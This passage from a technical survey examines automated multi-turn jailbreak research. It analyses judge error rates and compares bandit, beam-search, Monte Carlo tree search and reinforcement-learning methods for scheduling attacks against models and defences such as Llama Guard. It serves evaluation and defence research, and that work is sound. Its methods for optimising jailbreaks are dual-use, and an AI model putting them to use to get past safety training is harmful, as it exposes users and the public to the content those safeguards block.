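The fourth premise is harder to meet. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" prompts in that set of 160 and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A similar flaw in HarmBench would affect all five attacks, so it would distort the absolute rates more than the ranking.

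Judge errors can change the ranking as well. If α is the true success rate, the expected observed rate for single attempts is

observed rate = sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Suppose two models both fail half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 30%. On the second, its sensitivity is 76% and its false-positive rate is 16%. The measured failure rates are then 60% and 46%, a gap of 14 points between equally unsafe models, even though the same judge scored both with equal accuracy.

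The disagreement over Foot-in-the-Door suggests that error rates differ between attacks. Requiring three judges to agree removes many false positives, but it could also discard more real successes for one attack than for another. Zhang and colleagues' ranking therefore only partly satisfies the fourth premise.

The comparison may still be useful, because Chouldechova and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a valid comparison and large gaps can remain despite moderate judging errors. With both controls in place, Crescendo scored 67.3% on GPT-4o and Foot-in-the-Door scored 17.6%. For the two to be equally effective, the judges would have to miss most of Foot-in-the-Door's real successes or wrongly accept a large share of Crescendo's conversations. Much smaller errors could explain the seven-point gap between X-Teaming and Crescendo on GPT-5.

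### Why search magnifies judge errors

Nearly half of the reported failures in the retraction example were false alarms, and the share grows as failures become rarer. Take 10,000 conversations with a true failure rate of 1%, and a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%:

| | Conversations | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 198 |
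| Total | 10,000 | 288 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged conversations, about 31%, are real failures. The failure rate based on the judge's flags is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm by the judge more likely. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of attempts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm for a target that never fails is 1 − 0.98^10 = 18% in ten attempts and 64% in fifty, which would give the target a measured Success@50 of 64%.

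A tester that learns from the judge does even more damage. Suppose one strategy produces real failures 1% of the time, and the judge flags 2.9% of its conversations. Another produces no real failures, but its replies sound alarming and the judge flags 10% of them. Because the tester can't distinguish a weakness in the target from a weakness in the judge, it will shift to the second strategy, and eventually almost every failure it reports will be false.

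*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect using 6,642 human labels on four open models' replies to mostly single-turn attacks. On samples balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which excluded the easy refusals. The low accuracy therefore applies to the replies a search returns as successes, but not to ordinary replies. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, benefited especially from false positives.

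### Several judges, human checks and replication

A second judge helps most if the search has no access to its scores, and it must also make different mistakes from the first. If three judges had the rates above and independent errors, all three would flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations, but only 73% of real failures. MT-JailBench's three judges are all GPT-4o with different instructions, so their errors probably overlap and the real gain is smaller.

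Papers often cite agreement between judges as evidence, but it can be weaker evidence than it appears. Rahman and colleagues report that their judge agreed with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time, so the two disagreed on nearly one verdict in six. *REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming method with reported success rates of 100%, acknowledges the problem. In most disagreements, the judge that guided its search was stricter than the alternatives, which is reassuring. But the comparison covered five of 36 targets, and the paper does not establish what share of its successes are false.

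Human labels can settle that once failure is defined. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. Someone interested in real-world danger would label such replies differently.

If the aim is to find real failures, people can simply check every conversation the judge flags, 288 in the example. To estimate the failure rate, they also need to label some that it didn't flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such labels to correct the judge's figure:

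corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, here 98%. The example gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 1%, the true rate.

When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated specificity. If the labels give a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is 2.1%, and at 97% it falls below zero. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 750 labelled harmless conversations. The correction also becomes unstable if the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Reusing the labels for another model assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, an assumption that Chouldechova and colleagues reject. The labels should come from the same attack and the same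 target as the rate they correct.

Replication also guards against poor copies of rival attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt published attacks from their papers. For six that fell well short of their reported success rates, a closer pass over the implementation narrowed the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Small mismatches in control flow or retry rules noticeably lowered success rates. Such mismatches may partly explain why Chain of Attack scored 1% in one paper and 18.8% in another.

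MT-JailBench also relies on reimplemented attacks. In the original X-Teaming, the tester advances whenever the score stays the same or rises. In Zhang and colleagues' version, it advances only if the score beats the best so far, and it gets three retries per turn instead of four. X-Teaming trails Crescendo by less than eight points on three of the four targets, and these changes could explain some of that gap.

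## Bandit methods for choosing among known strategies

The best attack in MT-JailBench depended on the target, so a tester with a new model can't tell in advance which published strategy to use. Trying every strategy on every goal would show which works best, but with 70 strategies and 1,000 goals, that would take 70,000 attempts. Bandit methods take fewer attempts because the tester tries one strategy, checks whether it made the model fail, and uses the result to choose the next. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which is why researchers call the options "arms".

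### Exploration and exploitation

Suppose strategy A has succeeded in 8 of 20 conversations and strategy B in 1 of 4. Choosing A for its better record is called exploitation, while choosing B to learn more about it is called exploration. B may be worth trying again, because a strategy that works half the time would still succeed at most once in 31% of four-conversation trials.

The simplest compromise is the ε-greedy rule. The tester normally uses the strategy with the best record, but with a small probability ε, such as 10%, picks one at random. The random picks waste some of the budget, because a strategy that has failed fifty times is as likely to be chosen as one that has failed twice.

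The upper confidence bound (UCB) method directs exploration towards the strategies with the least data. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, use the standard formula:

score of strategy i = p̂_i + c · √(ln n / n_i)

Here p̂_i is the strategy's success rate so far, n_i is the number of times the tester has used it, n is the total number of trials, and c controls the amount of exploration. The tester uses the strategy with the highest score. With c = √2, A scores 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96 and B scores 0.25 + 1.26 = 1.51, so the tester tries B. If B fails five more times in a row, the tester returns to A. An untried strategy has an unlimited bonus, so the tester starts by using each strategy once.

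Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. For each strategy, the tester keeps a probability distribution over its possible success rates, usually a Beta distribution. This has two parameters, which increase by one with each success and each failure respectively. Beta(1, 1) treats all success rates as equally likely. If there are past data, the tester can start from a better guess. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) converts a past success rate p into

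Beta(5p + 1, 5(1 − p) + 1)

The 5 makes the past data count as much as five trials. The added 1 is a smoothing constant that stops a past rate of 0% or 100% from making the estimate too certain. A past rate of 36% gives Beta(2.8, 4.2). After one success and three failures, this becomes Beta(3.8, 7.2), and its mean drops from 0.40 to 3.8/11 = 0.345.

Before each choice, the tester draws a random value from every strategy's distribution and uses the strategy with the highest draw. An untried strategy at Beta(1, 1) would have a higher draw than the one at Beta(3.8, 7.2) 65% of the time. If the untried strategy then failed four times, that share would fall to 17%, so the tester explores less as evidence accumulates.

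### Regret, the best strategy and the best set

Regret is the usual measure of a bandit's performance. It is the number of successes the tester would expect from always using the best strategy, minus the number it expects from its actual choices:

regret after T trials = T · μ* − expected successes in T trials

where μ* is the best strategy's true success rate. If A really works 40% of the time and B 25%, ten conversations with B add 1.5 to the regret.

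Best-arm identification instead aims to name the best strategy at the end of a trial period. Successes during the trials don't count, so the tester can explore more. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models. In one version, the tester learned from 9,036 harmful requests, then stopped learning and applied the result to 1,239 new ones. In the other, it kept learning on the new requests, which added 5–6 points on average for two of the algorithms.

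Committing to one jailbreak too early can lower the success rate. Shukla and colleagues deliberately ordered the requests so that the first ones favoured a poor jailbreak. A tester that tried all 70 jailbreaks on those first requests and kept the one that did best then succeeded only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2% on the same ordering.

A third aim is to find one failure for each goal within K attempts, and the K strategies with the highest success rates may be a poor set for this. Two strategies that each succeed on 40% of goals cover 80% together if their successes don't overlap, but only 40% if they succeed on the same goals. A strategy with a 30% success rate is a better second choice than a duplicate with 40%, as long as its successes are on goals the first strategy misses. Regret doesn't account for this overlap because it counts successes on goals that another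 strategy has already broken. A tester with K attempts per goal should choose each further strategy for its success rate on the goals that the earlier ones leave unbroken.

### Scheduling thirty attacks

The experiments in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* measured success within K attempts. The tester had a fixed library of 30 attacks from Jailbreak Foundry and tried up to five on each of 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, stopping at the first success. Past success rates came from 50 other requests. The experiments compared four scheduling policies:

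- **Static order:** use the attacks with the highest past success rates first.
- **Model-ranked order:** have GPT-4o rank the attacks for each request, based on past success rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target. Its instructions encourage variety near the top.
- **Thompson sampling:** draw a value for each attack and sort by those values.
- **Model ranking with feedback:** start with GPT-4o's ranking and adjust it according to each attack's successes and failures so far.

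With Thompson sampling and with the adjusted ranking, the tester fixed the order before each request and updated it only afterwards. The results for Success@1, with and without past data, were:

| Policy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static order | 92% / 15% | 59% / 18% | 36% / 5% |
| Model-ranked order | 92% / 47% | 59% / 34% | 39% / 20% |
| Thompson sampling | 86.2% / 78% | 49.8% / 47% | 43.2% / 40% |
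| Model ranking with feedback | 92% / 47% | 55% / 50% | 44% / 32% |

Without past data, the static order is random. In this setting, Thompson sampling raised Success@1 on GPT-5.2 from 5% to 40% and Success@5 from 19% to 64%. Adding past data increased its Success@1 by only about three points, so feedback from the test requests largely made up for the lack of past data.

On DeepSeek, an easy target with good past data, Thompson sampling reached 86.2%, compared with 92% for the static order. The low strength given to past data probably explains this. An attack with a past rate of 92% starts at Beta(5.6, 1.4), which has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the value drawn for one of the other 29 attacks can easily be higher. Greater strength would reduce this unnecessary exploration but slow learning when the past data are wrong.

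Defences can make past data wrong. The experiments put three of them on GPT-5.2: Backtranslation, which tries to reconstruct the intent behind a request; SmoothLLM, which checks whether the replies stay consistent when the request changes slightly; and the detector Llama Guard. All the policies in this comparison had past data. Each cell shows Success@1 and Success@5:

| Policy | No defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard |
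|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static order | 36% / 77% | 12% / 62% | 27% / 51% | 3% / 19% |
| Model-ranked order | 39% / 79% | 31% / 67% | 27% / 54% | 5% / 28% |
| Thompson sampling | 43.2% / 77.6% | 25.4% / 62.2% | 26.2% / 54.8% | 5.4% / 25.4% |
| Model ranking with feedback | 44% / 79.8% | 39% / 67% | 27.6% / 55% | 14% / 34.6% |

Under Llama Guard, the attack with the best past record fell out of the top ten, while the attack ranked seventh rose to first. The static order's Success@3 was 19%, the same as its Success@5, so its fourth and fifth attacks broke no additional goals. Feedback helped under Llama Guard, especially when combined with GPT-4o's ranking, but under SmoothLLM it made almost no difference to the first attempt.

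GPT-4o's ranking used about 12,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per request on undefended GPT-5.2, compared with 2,400–3,500 for the attacks, although a cache supplied about 90% of the ranking's input.

The order of the requests also matters, because early results influence later choices. Across five orders, Success@5 for Thompson sampling varied by 2–8 points, depending on the target and defence. Under Llama Guard it varied by 7 points, about as much as Thompson sampling's average gain over the static order. The model ranking with feedback varied by at most 2 points. Its formula limits how far feedback can move an attack, because neighbouring ranks are one point apart in the score and nine failures without a success subtract only 2.3 points. This makes the ranking more stable but slower to correct a bad start.

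### Trained generators and combined instructions

A bandit can also choose among programs that write new messages. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses ten styles as arms, including slang, role play and hypothetical scenarios. Each style has its own generator, made by adding a small set of trained weights to the model Mistral-7B. Training rewarded a generator when Llama Guard classified its message as unsafe, and required no queries to the target. During the attack, a bandit picks a style for each message and learns from whether the target's reply is unsafe.

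On GPT-4o, the UCB version succeeded on 93.3% of goals within ten attempts, compared with 82.4% for Atoxia, an attack that learns beforehand and doesn't adapt to the target. With a single attempt, it succeeded on 29.8%, compared with 48.2% for Atoxia, a gap that Ziakas and colleagues attribute to exploration. The judge for these figures checked only for refusal phrases, so a useless reply could count as a success.

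A test on Llama 3.1 8B separated the bandit's contribution from that of the trained generators:

| | Random choice of style | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained generators | 55.8% | 58.7% |

These are Success@1 rates. With trained generators, the bandit added only 2.9 points, or about three of the 104 test goals.

Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses, but in their results the ε-greedy and UCB bandits had the same most-used style on only one of four models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ε-greedy bandit used uncommon dialects 71.3% of the time, while the UCB bandit used them only 10.3% of the time and used historical scenarios most often. A frequent choice may therefore reflect a few early successes rather than a particular weakness.

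With ten arms, a tester can try each one several times. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines 50,500 harmful queries with 13,311 tactics from an existing collection, which gives about 672 million pairs, too many to test each one. Its program uses a neural contextual bandit to generalise from the pairs it has tried. This small neural network predicts a pair's chance of success from numerical representations of the two texts.

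In each trial, the program samples 500 random pairs. A network estimates each pair's success and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the program draws a value for each pair from the resulting distribution, as in Thompson sampling. A language model then turns the pair with the highest draw into a message to the target. Llama Guard 2 judges the reply, and the program trains the network on the result. The program never reuses a successful pair, so it has to find others like it.

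Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials on each of three targets. On Llama 3 70B, random pairing succeeded in 8.8% of trials, a bandit that explored more in 15.5%, and one that exploited more in 45.0%. The more exploitative bandit's 4,500 successes used only 1,052 different queries, while the more exploratory one's 1,552 successes used 1,321, so the more exploratory bandit would be the better choice for a tester who wants variety.

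After this training, the more exploitative bandit succeeded on 93.4% of HarmBench behaviours against the same model, with up to 150 attempts at each. A 1.8% chance of success per attempt would produce that figure, so even a low false-positive rate in the judge could have inflated it considerably.

Information about the goal doesn't always help a bandit. When Shukla and colleagues tested subject areas that the tester had not trained on, plain Thompson sampling averaged 84.6%, while three contextual algorithms averaged 47–70%. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. In Zymet and colleagues' tests, the bandit learned faster when its text representation was trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together.

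### Bandits in multi-turn conversations

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about conversations. Shukla and colleagues describe their attacks as single-turn, and the programs by Ziakas, Zymet and their colleagues send one message and evaluate one reply. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* treats each attack as a single unit and learns only between requests, so it doesn't test choices within a conversation either.

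*RedTWIZ* is multi-turn. Its seven arms are strategies for whole conversations that try to get a coding assistant to produce malicious code or explanations. Horal and colleagues first ran 200 attacks, using the strategies in rotation, and then another 200 under one of four selection rules. The success rates in the second stage were:

| Selection rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
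|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| ε-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

The bandits helped most on Claude, where rotation did poorly. On Llama, most of the strategies already worked well, so there was less to gain from choosing between them.

The bandits may also have settled on the wrong strategy for Llama. Thompson sampling used 121 of its 200 attacks on code completion, which succeeded 86% of the time, and only two on code translation. Under rotation, code translation succeeded in 27 of 29 attacks, or 93%. With so few trials per strategy, chance could explain that difference, but it could also have led the bandits to the wrong strategy in the first stage. Horal and colleagues used UCB to select strategies in the competition they were preparing for, partly because it spread its choices more evenly.

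### First moves and whole paths

In the retraction example, D-D-C succeeds 30% of the time and the other seven paths succeed 2% of the time each. A bandit that chooses only the first move, with the rest random, has two arms. It learns to prefer D, but its average success rate is at most 9%. A bandit that chooses whole paths can reach 30%, but it has eight arms to explore.

The additional arms make the best one only slightly harder to identify. If the tester divides 80 conversations equally among the arms, D has an 88% chance of finishing ahead of C with two arms, and D-D-C has an 85% chance of finishing ahead of the seven other paths with eight. Each path gets only ten conversations instead of forty, but 30% is much easier to distinguish from 2% than 9% is. Combining different paths into one arm can therefore hide the difference the tester is looking for.

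This advantage disappears when there are too many paths to try. If a tester chooses among ten moves at each of five turns, there are 100,000 possible paths, and 1,000 conversations can cover at most 1% of them.

A third possibility is a bandit that chooses every message without using the conversation so far. *Efficient Jailbreak Attack Sequences on Large Language Models* (Ramesh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) uses an ε-greedy bandit of this kind. The bandit selects a category of message at each turn and keeps one average reward per category, even as the conversation grows.

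This design would fail in the retraction example. Under random play, C earns a reward in 3% of its uses and D in 0.7%, because the last move gets all the credit and D-D-C ends with C. A bandit that exploits this record will play C at every turn, but C-C-C succeeds only 2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for random play. Real targets may not behave this way, and Ramesh and colleagues report a 95% success rate, but the example shows that more data alone can't correct the mistake.

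### What regret theorems assume

Under UCB's standard guarantee, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of trials. The guarantee assumes that each arm has a fixed success rate, results are independent, and the set of arms stays the same. These assumptions are reasonable when the tester chooses whole strategies, starts each conversation fresh, and draws goals at random. They fail if the developer patches the target during the search, or if a move's chance of success depends on earlier messages.

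Ramesh and colleagues give a bound of this kind for their bandit. The expected number of times it selects an inferior category in T trials is at most

2 ln T / Δ²

where Δ is the difference between that category's success rate and the best one's. They acknowledge that rewards in their setting depend on earlier messages. But the formula gives each category a fixed average reward, and in the retraction example C has no such average: it works 30% of the time after D-D and 2% after anything else.

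Even when its assumptions hold, the bound can be too loose to be useful. For the bandit over whole paths, Δ is 0.28. With 1,000 conversations, the bound allows up to 176 uses of each of the seven inferior paths, or 1,233 in total, which is more than the number of conversations. With 10,000 conversations, it allows about 1,645 in total, or 16% of the conversations. The logarithmic guarantee also requires exploration to decrease over time. An ε-greedy bandit with a constant ε of 10% and eight arms would keep using at least 1.25% of its trials on each inferior arm, however long it ran.

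Judge errors add a term that grows in proportion to T in Ramesh and colleagues' analysis, so a longer search doesn't remove their effect.

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites the logarithmic bound as a reason for using UCB to choose among 31 techniques within a conversation. The program first narrows the list according to the phase of the conversation and the target's latest reply, and excludes techniques it has already used in that conversation. The available techniques and their chances of success therefore change from turn to turn. The theorem behind the bound doesn't cover this case, though UCB may still be a sensible rule of thumb.

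Some algorithms don't need fixed success rates. EXP3, one of the algorithms Shukla and colleagues tested, keeps its guarantee even if an opponent chooses the sequence of rewards. The guarantee compares the tester with the best single arm in hindsight, using the rewards that arm would have received at each step. This comparison can be misleading within a conversation. After D-D, a final C works 30% of the time, and the comparison would credit that result to a tester who always plays C, even though that tester never reaches D-D.

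## Tree search and trained policies for planning across turns

A bandit that ignores the conversation so far cannot learn that, in the retraction example, C works only after D-D. To learn this, a tester needs separate records for different points in the conversation. Tree search builds these records during the test. Each node is a conversation so far, and each branch is a possible next message. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model beforehand to choose messages based partly on their effect on later turns, so it needs little or no search during the test.

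### Beam search and pruning

In beam search, the tester keeps up to K conversations open. On each turn, it writes B alternative messages for every open conversation, sends them and scores the replies. It then keeps the K conversations with the best scores and drops the rest (pruning). Pruning stops the tree from growing exponentially by limiting each turn to at most K × B queries. With B = 10, K = 5 and five turns, the search takes 210 queries (10 on the first turn and 50 on each of the other four), compared with 111,110 for the full tree.

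In the retraction example, a tester with K = 1 tries D and C on the first turn, keeps the better one, and repeats this on the second and third turns, using six queries in all. If the score after each turn reflects the chance of an eventual retraction, the tester keeps D, then D-D, and finally D-D-C, which works 30% of the time.

A misleading score has the opposite effect. Suppose the judge scores how apologetic the target sounds, and each C adds 3 points while each D adds none. After two turns, C-C has 6 points, C-D and D-C have 3, and D-D has 0. A tester that prunes to three or fewer conversations has dropped D-D by then. Repeating the search doesn't help, because it drops the same opening every time.

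### Tempest and its replication

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) uses beam search to look for harmful replies. A judge based on GPT-4 scores each reply from 0 for a refusal to 10 for a fully harmful answer. The tester ranks conversations by their total score so far and discards those that stay at zero. It also collects partial concessions from all branches and uses them in later messages on every branch. An AI research system called Zochi designed and ran the experiments and wrote the paper, which people then checked and edited.

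The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, with 100 requests from JailbreakBench and at most five turns per conversation. Zhou and Arel compared Tempest with Crescendo and with GOAT, in which a language model picks from known jailbreak techniques as the conversation develops:

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, one run | 40.0% | 31.7% | 28.0% | 6 |
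| GOAT, one run | 55.7% | 46.6% | 55.0% | 6 |
| Crescendo, ten runs | 80.4% | 70.9% | 77.0% | 60 |
| GOAT, ten runs | 91.6% | 87.9% | 91.0% | 60 |
| Tempest, one tree | 100% | 97.0% | 92.0% | 44–52 |

The paper describes Tempest's result as a single attempt, but that attempt includes a whole search tree. Ten runs of GOAT are therefore a closer comparison than one, and against ten runs Tempest's lead on GPT-4 falls from fifty points to nine.

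The way queries are counted also favours Tempest. Tempest's figures are averages per successful attack, while GOAT's 60 is the total for ten runs, including any after the first success. On GPT-4, 53.4% of GOAT's first runs fail, so a tester who stopped at the first success would need each later run at most 53.4% of the time. The tester would therefore need at most 5.8 runs on average (1 + 9 × 0.534), or about 35 queries, compared with Tempest's 48.

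Zhou and Arel also varied the number of branches. Tempest succeeded on 41% of requests to GPT-4 with one branch and 97% with five. But more branches also mean more queries, and five independent tries with a 41% chance each could succeed as much as 93% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from pruning and shared information rather than from more tries.

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran the attack on ten newer models in December 2025. Young used the same 100 requests and allowed up to six branches and five turns. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the tester's messages and judged the replies, and only a score of 10 counted as a success.

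| Target | Success rate | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28.0 |

On Mistral Large 3, the search used 115 queries for 100 successes, so the first message nearly always worked, leaving little for planning to improve. Planning could matter more on the resistant models, but there the judge also checked up to 80 replies per request and could wrongly flag any of them. When Young had Llama Guard 3 check 500 conversations, it agreed with DeepSeek on 78.8%. DeepSeek alone flagged 74 conversations, and Llama Guard alone flagged 32.

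Young concludes that extended reasoning made Kimi K2 much safer, since the success rate fell from 97% to 42%. But part of that 55-point drop may reflect a smaller search, because pruning may have ended many of the searches on Kimi K2 Thinking early. A search that stops at the first success should use more queries on a more resistant target, yet it used only about a third as many on Kimi K2 Thinking as on GPT-OSS 20B.

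### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need a score for an unfinished conversation. It values each node by the results of complete conversations that passed through it. The tester repeats four steps:

1. **Selection:** start at the root and move down the tree, choosing the most promising move at each node, until reaching a node with an untried move.
2. **Expansion:** add a node for one untried move.
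3. **Simulation:** finish the conversation, usually with random moves, and have the judge decide whether it failed.
4. **Backing up values:** add the result to the record of every node on the path.

The usual selection rule is the UCB formula, applied separately at each node:

score of move a in state s = Q(s, a) / N(s, a) + λ · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward from conversations in which the attacker made move a in state s, and N(s, a) is the number of those conversations. N(s) is the number of conversations that have passed through s. The exploration constant λ plays the same role as c in the bandit formula.

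Here are six possible rounds in the retraction example, with λ = 1. The last two columns give retractions and conversations for each opening:

| Round | Choice | Conversation | Retraction? | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, untried | D-C-D | No | 0/1 | – |
| 2 | C, untried | C-D-C | No | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| 3 | Tie, picks D; adds D-D | D-D-C | Yes | 1/2 | 0/1 |
| 4 | D (1.24 to 1.05); adds D-C | D-C-C | No | 1/3 | 0/1 |
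| 5 | C (1.18 to 1.01); adds C-D | C-D-D | No | 1/3 | 0/2 |
| 6 | D (1.07 to 0.90), then D-D (2.05 to 1.05); adds D-D-D | D-D-D | No | 1/4 | 0/2 |

The retraction in round 3 raises the values of D and D-D, even though neither move produced it directly. In round 5, the tester goes back to C because it has tried C only once. In round 6, it returns to D-D, where it has not yet tried the winning move as a separate node.

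The early success was lucky, because a random last move after D-D leads to a retraction only 16% of the time. Ten conversations that open with D and continue at random have a 39% chance of producing no retractions. Monte Carlo tree search can therefore be slow to find a good opening, but unlike beam search, it has an exploration bonus that keeps the tester from permanently dropping one.

Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, applied this method to conversations of up to five turns. The tester has three kinds of move: introducing related topics, splitting the goal into smaller questions, and changing the role or setting. After each turn, it also puts the original harmful question to the target in the context built so far. GPT-4o rates the safety of the answer from 1 to 10, and a rating below 5 counts as a success. The results on HarmBench were:

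| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 11.0% | 11.0% | 39.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 14.0% | 13.0% | 57.0% | 19.5% | 1.0% |
| MUSE | 36.0% | 44.5% | 78.5% | 24.0% | 6.0% |

Three people labelled 500 replies to check the judge, and its verdicts matched their labels 88.8% of the time. Yan and colleagues picked the cut-off of 5 because it gave the best match on those same replies, so accuracy on new replies may be a little lower.

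MUSE's successful attacks took an average of 7.5 model calls on GPT-4o and 26.1 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These averages exclude calls made in failed searches, and 76% of the searches on GPT-4o failed.

It is also unclear how much the tree search contributed. Removing any one of the three kinds of move lowered the success rate on Llama 3 8B by 5–7 points, but those tests still used the tree search. A comparison with random choice among the same moves would have isolated the effect of the search.

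The tree's values also show which early turns put the target at risk. Yan and colleagues trained models to give safer replies at those turns as well as at the end of successful attacks. After this training, MUSE's success rate on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 78.5% to 47.5%, compared with 54.5% after standard safety training on preferred replies. On Llama 3 8B, which had supplied the training conversations, the rates after the two kinds of training were 1.5% and 3.5%, respectively.

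### When a tree beats a bandit on whole paths

A tree helps when conversations that share an opening provide information about one another. For an example where they provide very little, suppose there are ten possible moves on each of five turns, and that one of the 100,000 paths works 30% of the time while the rest work 2% of the time. Only one in 10,000 paths with the right first move is the good one, so under random play that move raises the success rate from 2% to 2.0028%. The tester would need about 50 million conversations with each opening before this difference equaled one standard error. Trying every path twenty times would take only two million conversations, so a bandit on whole paths does better here.

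Now suppose that each turn has one right move, which adds 5.6 percentage points to a base success rate of 2%. The best path still works 30% of the time, but the right first move now raises the success rate under random play from 4.2% to 9.8%. With about 41 conversations per opening, that difference equals one standard error. The tester can settle on an opening early and spend the rest of the budget on later moves.

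An intermediate score can also help. If wavering in the target's first reply predicts a later retraction, the tester can score that reply to compare openings without finishing the conversations. If the paths are unrelated and the scores are uninformative, a tree only saves the tester from repeating shared turns.

### A tree of turns and a tree of tokens

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, instead search a tree of the target's possible replies to a single prompt, where each branch is a possible next token. They ask whether the target can give a harmful reply with more than a certain probability, which they call the jailbreak oracle problem. If the target chooses among ten tokens at every step, a 20-token reply has 10^20 possible versions.

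Lin and colleagues' program, Boa, first samples replies in the ordinary way, since some prompts often lead to harmful replies. If none of those is harmful, it estimates how likely each partial reply is to become harmful and explores the most likely ones first. It drops any reply whose probability falls below a threshold set relative to the probability of a typical reply of the same length, because a fixed threshold would rule out every long reply.

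In a tree of turns, each branch is a message the tester chooses, and each reply is usually a single random sample. A tree of tokens instead branches over the replies the target might have given to one fixed message. A tester that sends a message once and gets a refusal has therefore followed only one path through the token tree. Searching that tree directly requires the target's token probabilities, whereas Tempest and MUSE need only its replies.

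### Moving the search into training

Tree search starts from scratch for each goal. In reinforcement learning, the tester first holds many practice conversations, and training makes the messages that led to failures more likely. During the test, the tester writes one message per turn without trying alternatives. If tree search takes 50 queries per goal and a trained tester takes 5, the queries saved equal a training run of 45,000 queries after 1,000 goals.

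Training requires credit assignment, which means working out which messages led to a reward that arrives only at the end. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several conversations with the same goal. Each conversation's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every message in an above-average conversation more likely and every message in a below-average one less likely.

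This is crude for any single conversation, because a useless message in a successful conversation gets as much credit as the one that mattered, but the errors average out over many conversations. In the retraction example, D gradually becomes the more likely opening because more of the conversations that start with it succeed.

Training this way is slow when successes are rare. If every conversation in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the tester learns nothing. With the example's 5.5% success rate under random play, this happens in 64% of groups of eight and 16% of groups of 32.

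### The value of a message beyond its reply

Belaire and colleagues, who object to treating each message as a bandit problem, add the value of what a message makes possible later:

Q(s, g) = E[R(reply) − R(message) + γ · V(s′)]

Here g is a strategic guide for the next message, R is a harm score, and V(s′) is the value of the resulting conversation. Setting γ to 0 gives the bandit version. In the retraction example, if γ = 0.9, only the final retraction is rewarded, and the attacker makes the best choices after the opening, then opening with D is worth 0.9² × 0.30 = 0.243 and opening with C is worth 0.016.

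This part of the argument is hard to dispute when early messages affect later replies. Learning long-term values may still not work better in practice, because the tester has to estimate V from noisy conversations.

Belaire and colleagues use hierarchical reinforcement learning, dividing the problem between two policies. The high-level policy chooses a guide, such as a persona or style, and learns from the formula above. The low-level policy writes the message one token at a time. To assign credit to tokens within the message, the program hides a token and measures how far the score drops. It also hides pairs of tokens, because two words can carry the same harmful meaning and hiding only one may barely change the score.

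The paper came out in August 2025, and a later revision added tests on GPT-5.4-mini. When that model could see the whole conversation, the hierarchical tester succeeded within five turns on 41.0% of HarmBench goals, compared with 20.0% for the best competing method. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 62.5% of goals, compared with 41.0% for X-Teaming.

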